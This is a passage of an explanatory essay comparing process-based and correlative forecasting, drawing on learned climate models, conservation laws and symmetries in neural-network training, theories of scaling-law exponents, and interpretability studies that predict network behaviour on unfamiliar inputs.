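With the original inputs, the flexible network had a lower error than the simple regression in the climate it was trained on. It did far worse than the regression in the warm climate, much as the most flexible species models did in Australia. Rescaling the inputs removed about four-fifths of the network's error in the warm climate. A network trained directly on that climate had an error of 363, so there was little room for further improvement.

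These errors are in predicting heating and moistening from given conditions, and even small ones can still build up once a network runs inside a climate model. Rescaling worked less well when Beucler and colleagues moved from the water-covered planet to one with continents, where the network with rescaled inputs had an error of 297 and plain linear regression had 242. They ranked the possible rescalings by how well each carried over from the cold climate to the reference climate, so their choice of rescaling relied on some evidence from a second climate.

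It helped the network that physicists knew relative humidity stays nearly the same as the planet warms. Relative humidity isn't conserved, and no budget equation singles it out. Physicists knew how the amount of water vapor air can hold rises with temperature, and they used that to turn an unfamiliar input into a familiar one.

### Learned models of the whole atmosphere

Researchers have since trained networks to replace most or all of an atmosphere model. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight such models from six groups. With one small exception, the groups trained them only on data from 1979 to 2014, from a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model. Each model took sea surface temperatures as input and simulated the atmosphere, first for 1979 to 2024 and then with the whole sea surface 2 °C or 4 °C warmer.

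On the historical climate, most of the learned models had smaller average errors than a conventional physics-based model. This comparison somewhat favors the learned models, because they were trained on the same dataset used to measure the errors. When the sea was warmer, the learned models no longer agreed with each other. Physics-based models predict that the air over the sea will warm about as much as the water and that the land will warm more. Two learned models came fairly close to this, two predicted that the land would warm but not by the extra amount, and three implausibly predicted that it would cool.

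One of the two better models was a version of NeuralGCM, which solves the standard equations for the motion of air and uses a network for the rest. The other, DLESyM, is made up entirely of networks, so a model could do better than the rest without built-in equations. The set-up may have helped DLESyM, though. It fills in "sea" temperatures over land from the nearest water, and these rose in the test too, while several of the other models kept theirs fixed. Henn and colleagues doubt that such choices explain all the differences.

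Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, warmed NeuralGCM's sea surface by 2 °C and 4 °C over 36 simulated years, with three runs each, and compared the results with conventional models. Global average temperature and rainfall changed by similar amounts in NeuralGCM and the conventional models, as did the main winds of the lower atmosphere. The warming high in the atmosphere and the stratospheric winds did not match.

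Within the historical record, the built-in equations gave no such advantage. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025) compared NeuralGCM with ACE2, a network without built-in equations for the motion of air. ACE2 captured the warming trends near the surface better, although a slightly modified version of it was among the models that cooled the land in the test by Henn and colleagues. The tests on European trees followed the same pattern.

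Other tests found that accuracy on familiar data is a poor guide to accuracy on unfamiliar data. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) reports that models combining physics with neural networks lost accuracy systematically as the test data departed from the training data, whatever the region, season or network design. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) tested a learned ocean model on simulated conditions from 6,000 years ago. The model captured the large-scale patterns and the seasons but did poorly on interactions in the ocean's interior. Further training that lowered its ordinary error did not reliably improve its results on the ancient climate.

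### A balanced budget with the wrong numbers in it

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of conservation, because the models also differ in many other ways. In *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) varied only conservation. They trained successors of ACE2 on output from SHiELD, a physics-based model, so that they could check predictions for any new climate by running SHiELD in that climate.

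In the training data for earlier versions, sea temperature and CO2 rose together, so training could not separate their effects. One version, given the observed warming of the sea since 1980 but a constant level of CO2, produced only about 0.3 °C of warming in the air, which is far too little. Henn and colleagues had left CO2 out of their comparison because it rises so steadily that a network can infer the date from it and reproduce the timing of particular events, such as a major El Niño (a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific).

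To break the link between CO2 and sea surface temperature, Clark and colleagues ran SHiELD with combinations of the two that have never occurred. The sea surface warmed by 1 °C a year for five years, and every 30 days the CO2 jumped to a random level between a quarter and four times a central value. They then trained networks with and without these extra runs, and with and without a rule that enforces energy conservation. Every version trained on 90 simulated years, so those with the extra runs had no more data than the others.

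With the sea 4 °C warmer, the network trained on the extra runs and given the energy rule reproduced SHiELD's pattern of surface warming with a typical error of only 0.22 °C. The accuracy came from the extra runs, and the energy rule had no clear effect. When CO2 was suddenly quadrupled in another test, an earlier network jumped almost immediately to the climate that should have taken years to develop. Adding the energy rule to a network without the extra runs slowed the jump, but not enough. Networks trained on the extra runs followed SHiELD closely with or without the rule, and approximately conserved energy even without it.

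The rule achieved so little because the network itself predicts most of the energy flows that the rule uses. After each six-hour step, the program adds up the energy entering and leaving the atmosphere, then shifts the temperature everywhere by the same amount so that the change in stored energy matches the net flow. If the atmosphere should gain 2 W/m² and the network predicts 5, the correction makes it gain 5, and the budget balances despite the error.

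Other learned models with exact conservation have had similar trouble. Chapman, Schreck and colleagues (2025), in *CAMulator*, built conservation of air mass, moisture and energy into their model, but it was still too cold at high latitudes when the sea was warmer than in its training data. They suspect this is because the model lacks interactive land and sea ice. Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2024), in *ACE2*, built the original version of that model to conserve dry air and moisture exactly, but described its separate responses to sea temperature and CO2 as "not entirely realistic".

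The extra runs came from SHiELD, a physics-based model, so they don't show that data can replace physics. On the real Earth, the sea has warmed as CO2 has risen, and nobody can quadruple the CO2 to see what happens. SHiELD produced conditions that the record doesn't contain, as the growth chamber did in the plant example. Clark and colleagues say that training data with arbitrary combinations of causes are available only to someone imitating an existing model. We don't yet know whether a network trained on observations could do as well.

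### What the laws contribute

Conservation laws hold in every climate, whereas a fitted curve may not, but the failures above show that this isn't enough to guarantee a good forecast. Conservation of air mass, for example, barely constrains how much the planet will warm. Conservation of energy is so useful because temperature, which scientists want to forecast, depends directly on stored energy. In CASTANEA, the conserved carbon bears only indirectly on where the tree can live. Mathematicians have also found conserved quantities in the training of neural networks, and there too we have to ask how directly they constrain what we want to predict.

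Even a conservation law for the right quantity fixes only a sum, not the individual terms. It is still useful because it turns a question about future temperature into questions about a few energy flows, which scientists can study separately. They can measure absorption by CO2 in a laboratory, observe reflected sunlight from a satellite and simulate a cloud in fine detail. An energy rule attached to a network also fixes a sum, but we lack this separate knowledge of its terms.

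### Are climate models partly correlative themselves?

A sceptic could object that climate science is a poor example of the lesson, because its models are partly correlative. Modelers fit the cloud formulas to the present climate, and those formulas account for much of the spread in climate sensitivity, from 1.8 to 5.6 °C. Irrgang and colleagues say there is no way to assess the models' skill at predicting future conditions, and Lai and colleagues agree that the lack of future data is a problem for both physics-based and learned models. *Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns* (2025) reports that physics-based models also fail to reproduce the observed pattern of surface warming. The models can also fail to conserve energy exactly. Clark and colleagues found 1.13 W/m² of heating in SHiELD that its energy budget does not account for, which is more than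 a quarter of the forcing from doubled CO2.

Most of this is true, so basing a climate model on physical processes doesn't guarantee that its numbers are right. But the fitted parts have to work within a budget, which limits the errors they can cause. A badly tuned cloud formula gives the wrong λ, and so too much warming or too little. The learned models in the comparison by Henn and colleagues had no such limit, and some simulated cooler continents in response to a hotter sea. SHiELD's unexplained heating is also about the same at one, two and four times the present CO2, so it should largely cancel when scientists subtract one climate from another. The fitting mainly uses the present climate, so the record of past projections is a partly independent check.

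How much of a forecast is correlative also depends on the quantity being forecast. The energy budget ties global temperature to a few energy flows, but it doesn't determine where rain will fall, and Huntingford and colleagues note that changes in rainfall remain very uncertain in many regions. The lesson about trusting process-based models can therefore apply much more to a climate model's prediction of the planet's average temperature than to the same model's prediction of rainfall over one valley.

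## Which equations govern a neural network and what they leave unpredicted

Physicists knew the equations for air, water and energy long before anyone built climate models from them. Simon and colleagues argue that neural network training also exposes its "equations of motion", since engineers choose the rule that changes the weights and can record every weight, intermediate value and error along the way. In their view, the process is visible but hard to predict, because billions of weights affect one another and nobody has found a simple description of the data.

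"Governing equations" can mean the rule that updates a network's weights, the computation that turns an input into an output, or laws for how the network behaves overall. Engineers know the first two exactly, but the laws of overall behaviour, which a forecaster usually needs, are mostly missing.

### Exact rules without a shortcut

The basic update rule is gradient descent, as in the plant example, although developers of large models use more elaborate versions. A computer carries out the updates exactly, apart from rounding. It also computes every step between a network's input and its output, so anyone who has the weights can reproduce the output. No part of a network is too small to compute, unlike the clouds in a climate model.

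Deep learning is in an unusual position for a science. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* says that physicists typically found special cases before the more general law, as with Newton's second law and relativity, whereas deep learning researchers already have the lowest-level laws.

But exact rules don't provide a forecast that takes less computing than training. A climate model can reach the year 2100 decades before the planet does, whereas applying the update rule from the first step to the last is the training run itself. The rule also contains a term that nobody can write down in advance, the slope at each step, which depends on the training data. That data was one measurement for the plant, but it can be trillions of tokens of text for a large language model.

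Predicting a network without following every part would require an aggregate law, which relates a few summary quantities. The gas law PV = nRT, for example, gives the pressure of a gas from its volume, temperature and amount, without anyone tracking its molecules. A comparable law for a network would predict the loss, or perhaps how often the network refuses dangerous requests, from the data, architecture and training method.

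Simon and colleagues hope to derive such laws from first principles, and they call the theory they expect to emerge "learning mechanics". It would mainly predict averages and other coarse statistics. They consider it far from what they call a model's psychology, meaning its capabilities, personality and goals. A critic on the forum LessWrong adds in *Quick paper review* that learning mechanics isn't meant to recover the algorithms a particular network has learned. A complete learning mechanics would therefore probably help much more with forecasting loss than refusals.

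### A conserved quantity in a network with two weights

In physics, the easiest way to learn about a complicated motion is often to find a quantity that stays constant. Some quantities also stay constant during training, and a network with just two weights can show one.

Suppose the output is abx, where x is the input and a and b are weights. The error depends on a and b only through their product ab. Let g be the slope of the error with respect to ab. The slope with respect to a is then bg, and the slope with respect to b is ag. If gradient descent took infinitely small steps, an idealization called gradient flow, the weights would change at the rates

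da/dt = −bg and db/dt = −ag

The rate of change of a² − b² is therefore

2a × (−bg) − 2b × (−ag) = −2abg + 2abg = 0

So a² − b² keeps its starting value throughout training, whatever the data and whatever the measure of error.

Real training takes finite steps. One step with learning rate η changes a to a − ηbg and b to b − ηag, and this gives

(a − ηbg)² − (b − ηag)² = (a² − b²)(1 − η²g²)

The terms with a single η cancel as before, but the terms with η² do not. Each step therefore multiplies the "conserved" quantity by 1 − η²g², which is very close to 1 when the steps are small.

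The plant has a single record, growth of 0.4 at 10 °C, so the squared error is (10ab − 0.4)² and g = 20 × (10ab − 0.4). If training starts at a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, then ab is 0.03, g is −2 and a² − b² is 0.08.

| | Gradient flow | η = 0.01 | η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a² − b² at the start | 0.0800 | 0.0800 | 0.0800 |
| a² − b² after one step | – | 0.07997 | 0.0768 |
| a² − b² at the end of training | 0.0800 | 0.0799 | about 0.044 |
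| Final weights a and b | 0.311 and 0.129 | 0.311 and 0.129 | 0.260 and 0.154 |
| Predicted growth at 33 °C | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.32 |

With η = 0.01, the conservation law holds almost exactly. With η = 0.1, the network alternately overshoots and undershoots the record, and the error rises to almost three times its starting value before it falls. By the end of training, a² − b² has lost nearly half its value.

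The last row matters most for forecasting. In all three cases the product ab ends at 0.04, so the networks make the same prediction at every temperature, including the same bad one at 33 °C. A network that started with two equal weights would keep a² − b² = 0 throughout training, finish with both weights at 0.2, and also predict 1.32 at 33 °C.

### Why the symmetry hides what a forecaster wants

The conservation law comes from a symmetry. Doubling a and halving b leaves ab unchanged, so the predictions and the error don't change either. The error is therefore the same everywhere on a curve of weight pairs with the same product. Gradient descent follows the slope of the error, so it moves the weights at right angles to these curves. a² − b² is constant along any path that crosses all the curves at right angles. These paths bend, but a finite step is straight, so each step leaves its path slightly.

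In physics, Noether's theorem links symmetries to conserved quantities. Energy, for instance, is conserved because the laws of physics do not change over time. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) proves a counterpart for neural networks. Under one technical condition, every smooth symmetry of the error gives a quantity that stays constant under gradient flow. The paper describes three families of symmetry common in modern networks.

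| Change that leaves the output the same | Where it occurs | What stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the same number to a group of weights | Just before the softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities | The sum of the weights |
| Multiplying a group of weights by a positive number | Before a normalization step, which rescales signals to a standard size | The sum of their squares |
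| Multiplying one group of weights and dividing another by the same number | The weights into and out of a neuron that replaces negative numbers with zero | The difference between the two sums of squares |

Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023), in *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, developed a method for counting a network's conservation laws. Their theory covers only gradient flow, and they note that finite steps disrupt exact conservation.

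Kunin and colleagues derived equations for how the quantities drift when training takes finite steps, and tested them on VGG-16, an image-recognition network. The researchers describe the paths of individual weights as noisy and chaotic, but the combinations of weights picked out by the symmetries changed smoothly, and the equations described them well. So mathematicians can make exact statements about the training of a realistic network, even where the simple conservation law fails.

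Tanaka and Kunin (2021) point out in *Noether's Learning Dynamics* that training can lack a symmetry that the error has. For example, doubling all the weights that feed into a normalization layer doesn't change the output, but it halves the slope of the error. A training step with the same learning rate η is then half as long, and because the weights are twice as large, it turns their direction only a quarter as far. Tanaka and Kunin argue that this asymmetry helps make modern networks efficient and stable to train.

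These conserved quantities exist because certain changes to the weights have no effect on the output. Knowing that a² − b² is 0.08 doesn't narrow down ab, and only distinguishes between networks that compute the same thing. These quantities are therefore much less useful for forecasting behaviour than energy is in a climate model.

Kunin and colleagues stress that their symmetries are present for any dataset. This makes the results very general, but it also means the conservation laws are the same for a network trained on poetry and one trained on code. The laws are also few compared with the number of weights. A layer of 1,000 neurons, each with 1,000 incoming and 1,000 outgoing weights, has two million weights, but the symmetry in the table's last row gives it only 1,000 conserved quantities.

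Conserved quantities still have some effect on behaviour, because they affect how fast a network learns. Under gradient flow, ab changes at the rate −g(a² + b²). At the start of the example, a² + b² is 0.10, while two equal weights with the same product would give 0.06, so the unequal weights learn about 1.7 times as fast. With a single record, both networks still arrive at the same answer. But a large network can fit its training data in many ways, and how fast its different parts learn helps determine which one it finds. Simon and colleagues report that changing the size of the starting weights can lead to quite different kinds of solution. A forecast could therefore use a conserved quantity, but it would also need g, which depends on the data.

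### How much theorists can explain about training

Mathematicians have had more success with simplified networks such as deep linear networks, which multiply their input by one set of weights after another and leave out steps such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The two-weight network is the smallest example. Under suitable assumptions about the data and the starting weights, theorists can solve the gradient flow equations of a deep linear network for all of training.

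The solution shows that such a network learns strong patterns before weak ones. Suppose each pattern has its own pair of equal weights, and gradient flow on half the squared error moves their product from 0.001 toward the pattern's strength. A pattern of strength 1 is half learned at time 3.5, and one of strength 0.1 at time 23. Researchers have seen a similar order in ordinary networks, which often learn simpler functions first. But the exact solution doesn't apply to them, and a linear network can't represent plant growth that rises with temperature and then falls.

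Theorists can also let the number of neurons in each layer go to infinity. Networks then simplify in one of two ways, depending on how strongly the designer scales down the output. In the "lazy" case, each weight hardly moves, and the network behaves like a linear regression on fixed features of the input. Theorists can accurately predict its error on new data if they account for the data's structure. In the "rich" case, the weights move enough for the network to learn its own features, as networks used in practice do.

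Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment that varies only this scaling. A network of 200 neurons was trained to imitate one with three. When its output was multiplied by 0.1, its weights grew and clustered around the three directions used by the smaller network. When its output was multiplied by 30, the weights barely moved, although the error still fell.

With theory of the rich case, developers can tune the learning rate on a small network and reuse it on a much larger one. But the theory describes an infinite limit and doesn't fully explain why the method works at realistic sizes. Simon and colleagues say that many theorists regard real networks as approximations to infinite ones, much as a grid of boxes approximates a continuous atmosphere. They call this the "Discretization Hypothesis" and note that nobody has proved it or even stated it precisely. Climate modelers, by contrast,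 start with the equations for the continuous atmosphere and build the grid from them.

A third regularity came from experiments. Near a minimum of the error, the slope is roughly the curvature c times the distance from the minimum, so a step multiplies that distance by about 1 − ηc. If c is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, and every step overshoots by more than the last. Simon and colleagues describe experiments on three kinds of image network in which each step used all the training data. The curvature rose to about 2/η and then hovered there, but training did not blow up. This regime is called the edge of stability.

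The two-weight network shows how training can still converge after reaching this limit. Its curvature at the end of training is 200 × (a² + b²), which would be 22.6 at the weights that gradient flow reaches. With η = 0.1 the limit is 20, so training cannot settle at those weights. Instead, the steps overshoot and g becomes large, which shrinks a² − b² through the factor 1 − η²g², whereas gradient flow would conserve it. This makes the weights more equal and lowers the curvature to about 18, where training can settle.

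Theorists now have a good account of why the curvature of larger networks stops rising near 2/η. Oscillations push the weights toward flatter regions, and when each step uses all the data, an equation for gradient flow with a penalty on curvature closely follows the whole training path of realistic networks. Theorists have not yet fully extended this account to training on random batches, which is the usual practice, and they can't explain why the curvature rises, except in simple networks. How curvature affects performance on new data is also an open question. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (Borras and Arvanitidis, 2026) continues this line of research.

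These results describe weights, errors and the shape of the error surface. Simon and colleagues come closest to a regularity in outputs when they discuss image generators with different architectures. Trained on the same images and given the same random noise, these generators produced nearly identical pictures. This suggests that the data can matter more than the architecture for what a network does, which makes the lack of a theory of data more serious.

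### Where the exponents of scaling laws come from

Developers rely on scaling laws more than on any other regularity, but theorists still disagree about what sets their exponents. The exponent for data determines how quickly the reducible part of the loss shrinks as the training set grows. Ten times the data removes about 35 percent of the reducible loss if the exponent is 0.185, and about 54 percent if it is 1/3.

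In April 2026, Simon and colleagues wrote that no framework could reliably predict the exponents in advance across realistic settings. They listed this among the field's open problems, though they cited one recent paper as progress. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* explains that a solution would be valuable because an exponent is a single number that reflects the data, the architecture and the training method together. A theory that predicts it correctly has therefore probably found the right concepts.

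*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the scaling exponent for data from two properties of text. The relation between two words weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as 1/n^β. More context also makes the next token easier to predict, and the remaining avoidable uncertainty falls roughly as 1/n^γ, where n is the length of the context.

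The argument then takes two steps. In a sample of P tokens, chance fluctuations in these relations have a size of about 1/√P, so a network can only learn relations stronger than that. Setting 1/n^β equal to 1/√P gives the longest distance at which context is still useful:

n = P^(1/(2β))

If the network makes good use of all the context within that distance, its avoidable loss is about 1/n^γ, which equals

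1/P^(γ/(2β))

The predicted exponent is therefore γ/(2β). For TinyStories, a collection of short machine-written stories, Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, they measured 0.265 and 0.94, which gives 0.141. They trained small language models on varying amounts of each text, and the losses fell at about the predicted rates. The theory also predicts how to rescale the learning curves for different context lengths so that they coincide, and the rescaled curves largely did.

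This is much closer to a process-based model than a fitted power law is. The formula for the exponent has no adjustable constants, and β comes from counting words, without training a network. But γ requires trained networks, because counting every possible long context is infeasible. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it from the losses of their largest training runs on the same text, so the prediction partly depends on the training it is meant to forecast. They also assume that the network quickly learns to use any context within reach, and they expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks.

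The tests reached contexts of a few tens of tokens, while leading models train on trillions of tokens and can read more than 100,000 at once. In the Wikipedia text, the relations between words weaken at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens. If the theory is right, the exponent should presumably change once a network has enough data to use longer contexts. A curve fitted to the smaller runs would not show this change, but someone with the theory would at least know to measure the longer-range relations first.

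Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, defend a rival view, in which the exponents hardly depend on the data. They trace the loss to three sources:

- As a network becomes confident in its predictions, the softmax makes the slopes shrink, and the loss falls as one over the cube root of training time.
- A network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. This error is inversely proportional to the network's width.
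- Successive layers make similar small corrections whose errors average out, which leaves an error inversely proportional to the number of layers.

The number of weights is roughly 12 × width² × depth. If width and depth grow in proportion, both increase as the cube root of the number of weights, so the exponent for size is also 1/3. When training uses each token only once, training time is roughly proportional to the amount of data, so the exponent for data is 1/3 too. On this view, different data and architectures change only the coefficient that multiplies each term.

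The published fits are broadly compatible with 1/3, since the two fits of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gave exponents of 0.28 and 0.37 for data. When Liu and Gore let the exponent for training time vary on four models from the public Pythia set, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37. In most of their other comparisons, however, they fixed the exponents at the theoretical values, fitted only the coefficients and left out runs with too little training. Mlodozeniec and Frei showed that many different curves can match the same runs, so a good fit with 1/3 is fairly weak evidence that the exponent is exactly 1/3. Liu and Gore call their proposal a hypothesis that needs further verification.

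They suggest that both theories may be right at different stages, with exponents that depend on the data early in training and equal 1/3 later. Some of the disagreement may also come from the set-up, because Cagnetta and colleagues studied networks limited only by the amount of text, while Liu and Gore mainly consider training that uses each piece of text once.

The two theories differ on what would happen if a developer switched to an unfamiliar kind of text. According to Cagnetta and colleagues, the exponent would change, and statistics of the new text would help predict it. According to Liu and Gore, the exponent would stay the same and the coefficients would change, but nobody has a formula for the coefficients yet. Either way, the developer would need some training runs on the new text.

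Other theoretical work from 2026 is narrower or begins with a fitted law. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) derives exact scaling laws for a toy model that predicts each token from the previous one alone. The derived curves closely matched experiments on real text, but Enoch and Dohmatob say that first-principles explanations remain limited even in simple settings. *Meta-Scaling Laws* (2026) gives a rule that predicts, to within 3 percent, how transforming the data changes a scaling law's exponent. The paper uses a law fitted to general text to forecast the scaling of models trained on health records. Because the method still needs that first fitted law, it extends a correlative model to new data without explaining where the exponent comes from.

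The open problems surveyed in *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) still include what produces power-law scaling and when it breaks down. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) cautions that scaling laws, unlike physical laws, lack the support of centuries of precise experiments.

### Running the network instead

A trained network is an exact, executable description of itself, so anyone who wants to know what it will do can run it. Climate scientists have no such copy of the Earth to experiment on. One could therefore argue that none of this theory is necessary for networks.

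For a question about a particular input, running the model gives an answer that a theory of training could hardly improve on. If a bank wants to know how a model answers a certain letter from a customer, it can give the model the letter. If the program picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the bank can repeat the run and count how often each answer appears.

Running the network, however, shows its output only for the inputs someone supplies, and there are too many possible inputs to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible inputs of just 100 tokens. Testers have to try a sample and assume that the network behaves similarly on the rest. Suppose a model fails badly in one conversation out of a million. A test of 10,000 conversations then has about a 1 percent chance of containing even one failure, while 100 million conversations with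 real users would contain about 100.

That calculation still assumes that users' conversations resemble the test conversations. In no-analog conditions they don't, and more test conversations of the same kind won't help, just as more field records of the same kind wouldn't help with the plant. Users may bring up events that happened after the test, or connect the model to software that didn't exist then. They also react to what the model writes, so their second message depends on how they respond to the first answer, and nobody has an equation for that response.

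Climate forecasts have a similar gap, since no law of physics determines how much CO2 people will emit. Scientists therefore run their models for several emissions scenarios. This works fairly well for global temperature because, to a good approximation, emissions affect it through a few quantities, such as the total forcing. Two very different economies that lead to the same forcing would produce about the same warming. There is no known summary of this kind for a language model's input, and adding the word "not" to a long document can reverse the correct answer to a question about it.

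A developer deciding whether to train a larger model also can't run it beforehand, and can only run the smaller models that already exist. The larger model's behaviour will depend on its update rule, which the developer knows exactly, and on the training text, which people wrote for many different reasons.

### The missing theory of text

Zipf's law is an observed regularity of text in which a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank in a list of the most common words. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, derives a neural scaling law from Zipf's law using explicit assumptions. Vocabulary grows as a power of the length of a text, the information in the text follows the same pattern, and limited data and computing then turn this into a power law for the loss. The derivation doesn't explain why the information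 in human language follows this pattern. It rests on an observed regularity of language, which people could in principle change by writing differently.

Simon and colleagues agree that the field needs a theory of data as well as a theory of learning. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* says that its author has yet to find a satisfying theory of data. A commenter on *Quick paper review* argues that data should have priority, because sophisticated theories of training have been so hard to connect to the most advanced models. The reviewer replies that what a network learns from its data also depends on the network, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of text. The reviewer also doubts that an adequate explanation must exist in either the data or the network.

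The image generators with different architectures partly support the commenter. But even a good statistical theory of text would mostly describe averages over the kind of text it covers. It might predict the loss on next year's news articles if they have the same statistics as this year's. To predict the answer to one unusual request, a forecaster would also need to know how the particular network processes that request.

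## Whether mechanisms found in a trained network predict its behaviour on new inputs

Even without a theory of text, a forecaster can study a single trained network. Its weights are fixed, so only the inputs can differ from those already observed. Retraining can change the mechanisms themselves, but that is a separate problem. Mechanistic interpretability should have its best chance of predicting behaviour here, because the weights that researchers examined will also process the new inputs.

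The tests resemble those on European trees. Researchers identify the mechanism a network uses on familiar inputs and then give the network unfamiliar ones. They compare predictions of its behaviour based on that mechanism with predictions based on something simpler, such as the network's confidence in its answer.

### How researchers identify a mechanism

To identify a mechanism, researchers propose an intermediate variable, change it inside the running network and check whether the output changes as expected.

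Suppose a language model has to decide whether a price of $9 falls between $2 and $8. The correct rule is that the price must be above the lower limit and below the upper one. A researcher might propose that the network checks these two conditions separately and then combines the results.

A running network produces intermediate values called activations. Suppose two of them are (3, 5) for this question and (7, 1) for a second question, about a $6 item and a range of $4 to $15. The researcher can replace the 3 with the 7 while the network is processing the first question, which gives (7, 5), and let the network finish. If that value represents the result of the upper check, the $9 item now passes both checks, and the answer should change from "no" to "yes".

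One success doesn't show that the first value carries the upper check, because it might carry the final answer instead. A third question, about a $2 item and a range of $5 to $10, can distinguish the two. The item passes the upper check but fails the lower one, so copying in a passed upper check should leave the answer at "no", whereas copying in a final "yes" would change it.

Real variables are usually spread over many activations. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, locate them by using gradient descent to adjust a combination of activations until the swaps give the answers that the proposed rule implies. The share of swaps that give those answers measures how well the rule describes the network.

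Such a description can serve as a process-based model because it represents the steps between input and output. If the network follows the same steps for prices in another currency, the description should still hold.

### Does the network still use the mechanism?

Huang and colleagues tested this by trying to predict which answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion weights, were wrong. They used five tasks and changed the inputs to each in two ways, for example by adding typing errors or rephrasing the question. The changes left the correct method the same but made the network less accurate.

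The researchers' main method is counterfactual simulation. If a new question gives prices in lira, for example, they take the internal value of a check from that question and insert it into several dollar questions that the network answered correctly. If the network computed the check properly for lira, its answers to the dollar questions should then be the ones the rule implies. If they aren't, its answer to the lira question is probably wrong.

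The table compares this with the probability that the network assigns to its own answer and with a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognize correct answers from the activations at the end of the question. The scores are AUCs, here the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Where a method had several versions, the table gives the highest reported score.

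| Task and inputs | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, in dollars | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| Price range, in another currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Completing a sentence with the right name | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| The same, with names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.785 |
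| The same, with distracting text added | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

The results on the price task follow the same pattern as the ecological tests. The probe was best on familiar inputs but lost most of its advantage over guessing when the currency changed, while counterfactual simulation lost little. Counterfactual simulation was best in eight of the ten changed settings, and its average AUC across all ten was about 14 percent higher than that of earlier methods.

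Locating the mechanism also improved the probe. When Huang and colleagues trained it on the activations that carry the causal variable, it scored higher in six of the ten changed settings and about the same in the other four.

The advantage was smallest on the exam questions, where the researchers knew least about the mechanism. The questions cover subjects from abstract algebra to international law, and the proposed mechanism represented little more than their multiple-choice format. Passing the swap test also didn't guarantee good predictions. Some activations in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly, probably because the network computes them easily whether or not it then answers correctly.

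This method also requires running the network on the new input, then several more times for the transplants, so it is more like examining an existing tree than forecasting a forest in 2080. Users can apply it to identify which answers to distrust, which is valuable when nobody knows the right answer, but developers can't use it to predict how the network will respond to inputs that nobody has supplied.

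### Forecasts from familiar inputs alone

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to judge sequences of brackets, using examples that fit two different rules. Under the counting rule, a sequence is valid if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones, counting from the start of the sequence.

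The sequence `())(` distinguishes the rules. It passes the counting rule because it has two brackets of each kind, but its third bracket has no opening bracket to close. Li and colleagues left all such sequences out of the training data. Every network reached at least 99 percent accuracy on sequences like those in its training data, so ordinary testing could not reveal which rule it had learned.

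On 1,000 of the omitted sequences, some networks followed the counting rule and others mostly followed the nesting rule. Eighteen followed neither rule and judged each sequence by its first bracket alone. They didn't do this on familiar sequences, where it would have caused many errors.

Li and colleagues then looked for a sign of the nesting rule in how the networks processed familiar sequences. They examined attention heads, components that determine how much the network draws on each earlier token. Some heads consistently distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with such a head rejected most of the omitted sequences, as the nesting rule requires. About a third of the networks that rejected most of these sequences had no such head.

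A simpler predictor did better at first. Li and colleagues tried to predict the rule from three training settings: the number of layers, the number of attention heads in each layer, and the strength of weight decay, which keeps weights small. The table shows the AUCs for networks not used in the fitting.

| Information used | Held-out networks with familiar settings | Held-out networks with a new combination of settings |
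|---|---|---|
| Training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Presence of the attention head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |

With a new combination, the training settings were almost useless for prediction, while the internal evidence kept much of its value. But the general statistics, 15 numbers such as the largest attention weight, predicted slightly better than the head did, and calculating them required no hypothesis about nesting. In this test, looking inside the network improved prediction, but identifying a meaningful part of it gave no further improvement.

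The head wasn't always part of the mechanism, either. Li and colleagues disabled the networks' attention patterns by forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier tokens. Networks with one type of head then followed the nesting rule less closely, as expected if the head helped to apply it. Networks with the other type followed the rule more closely, so that type of head had been suppressing the rule even though it predicted that the network would follow it.

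In a second experiment, 79 networks with about 19 million weights learned to turn English statements into questions. A similar head again predicted which rule they would use on new sentences, with an AUC of 0.76, but disabling it had almost no effect. These predictions are correlative in the sense used here, although the predictor is inside the network. An ecologist could similarly predict frost tolerance from leaf shape without knowing whether the shape protects the plant. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns more generally that predictive accuracy alone does not establish a mechanism that anyone could manipulate.

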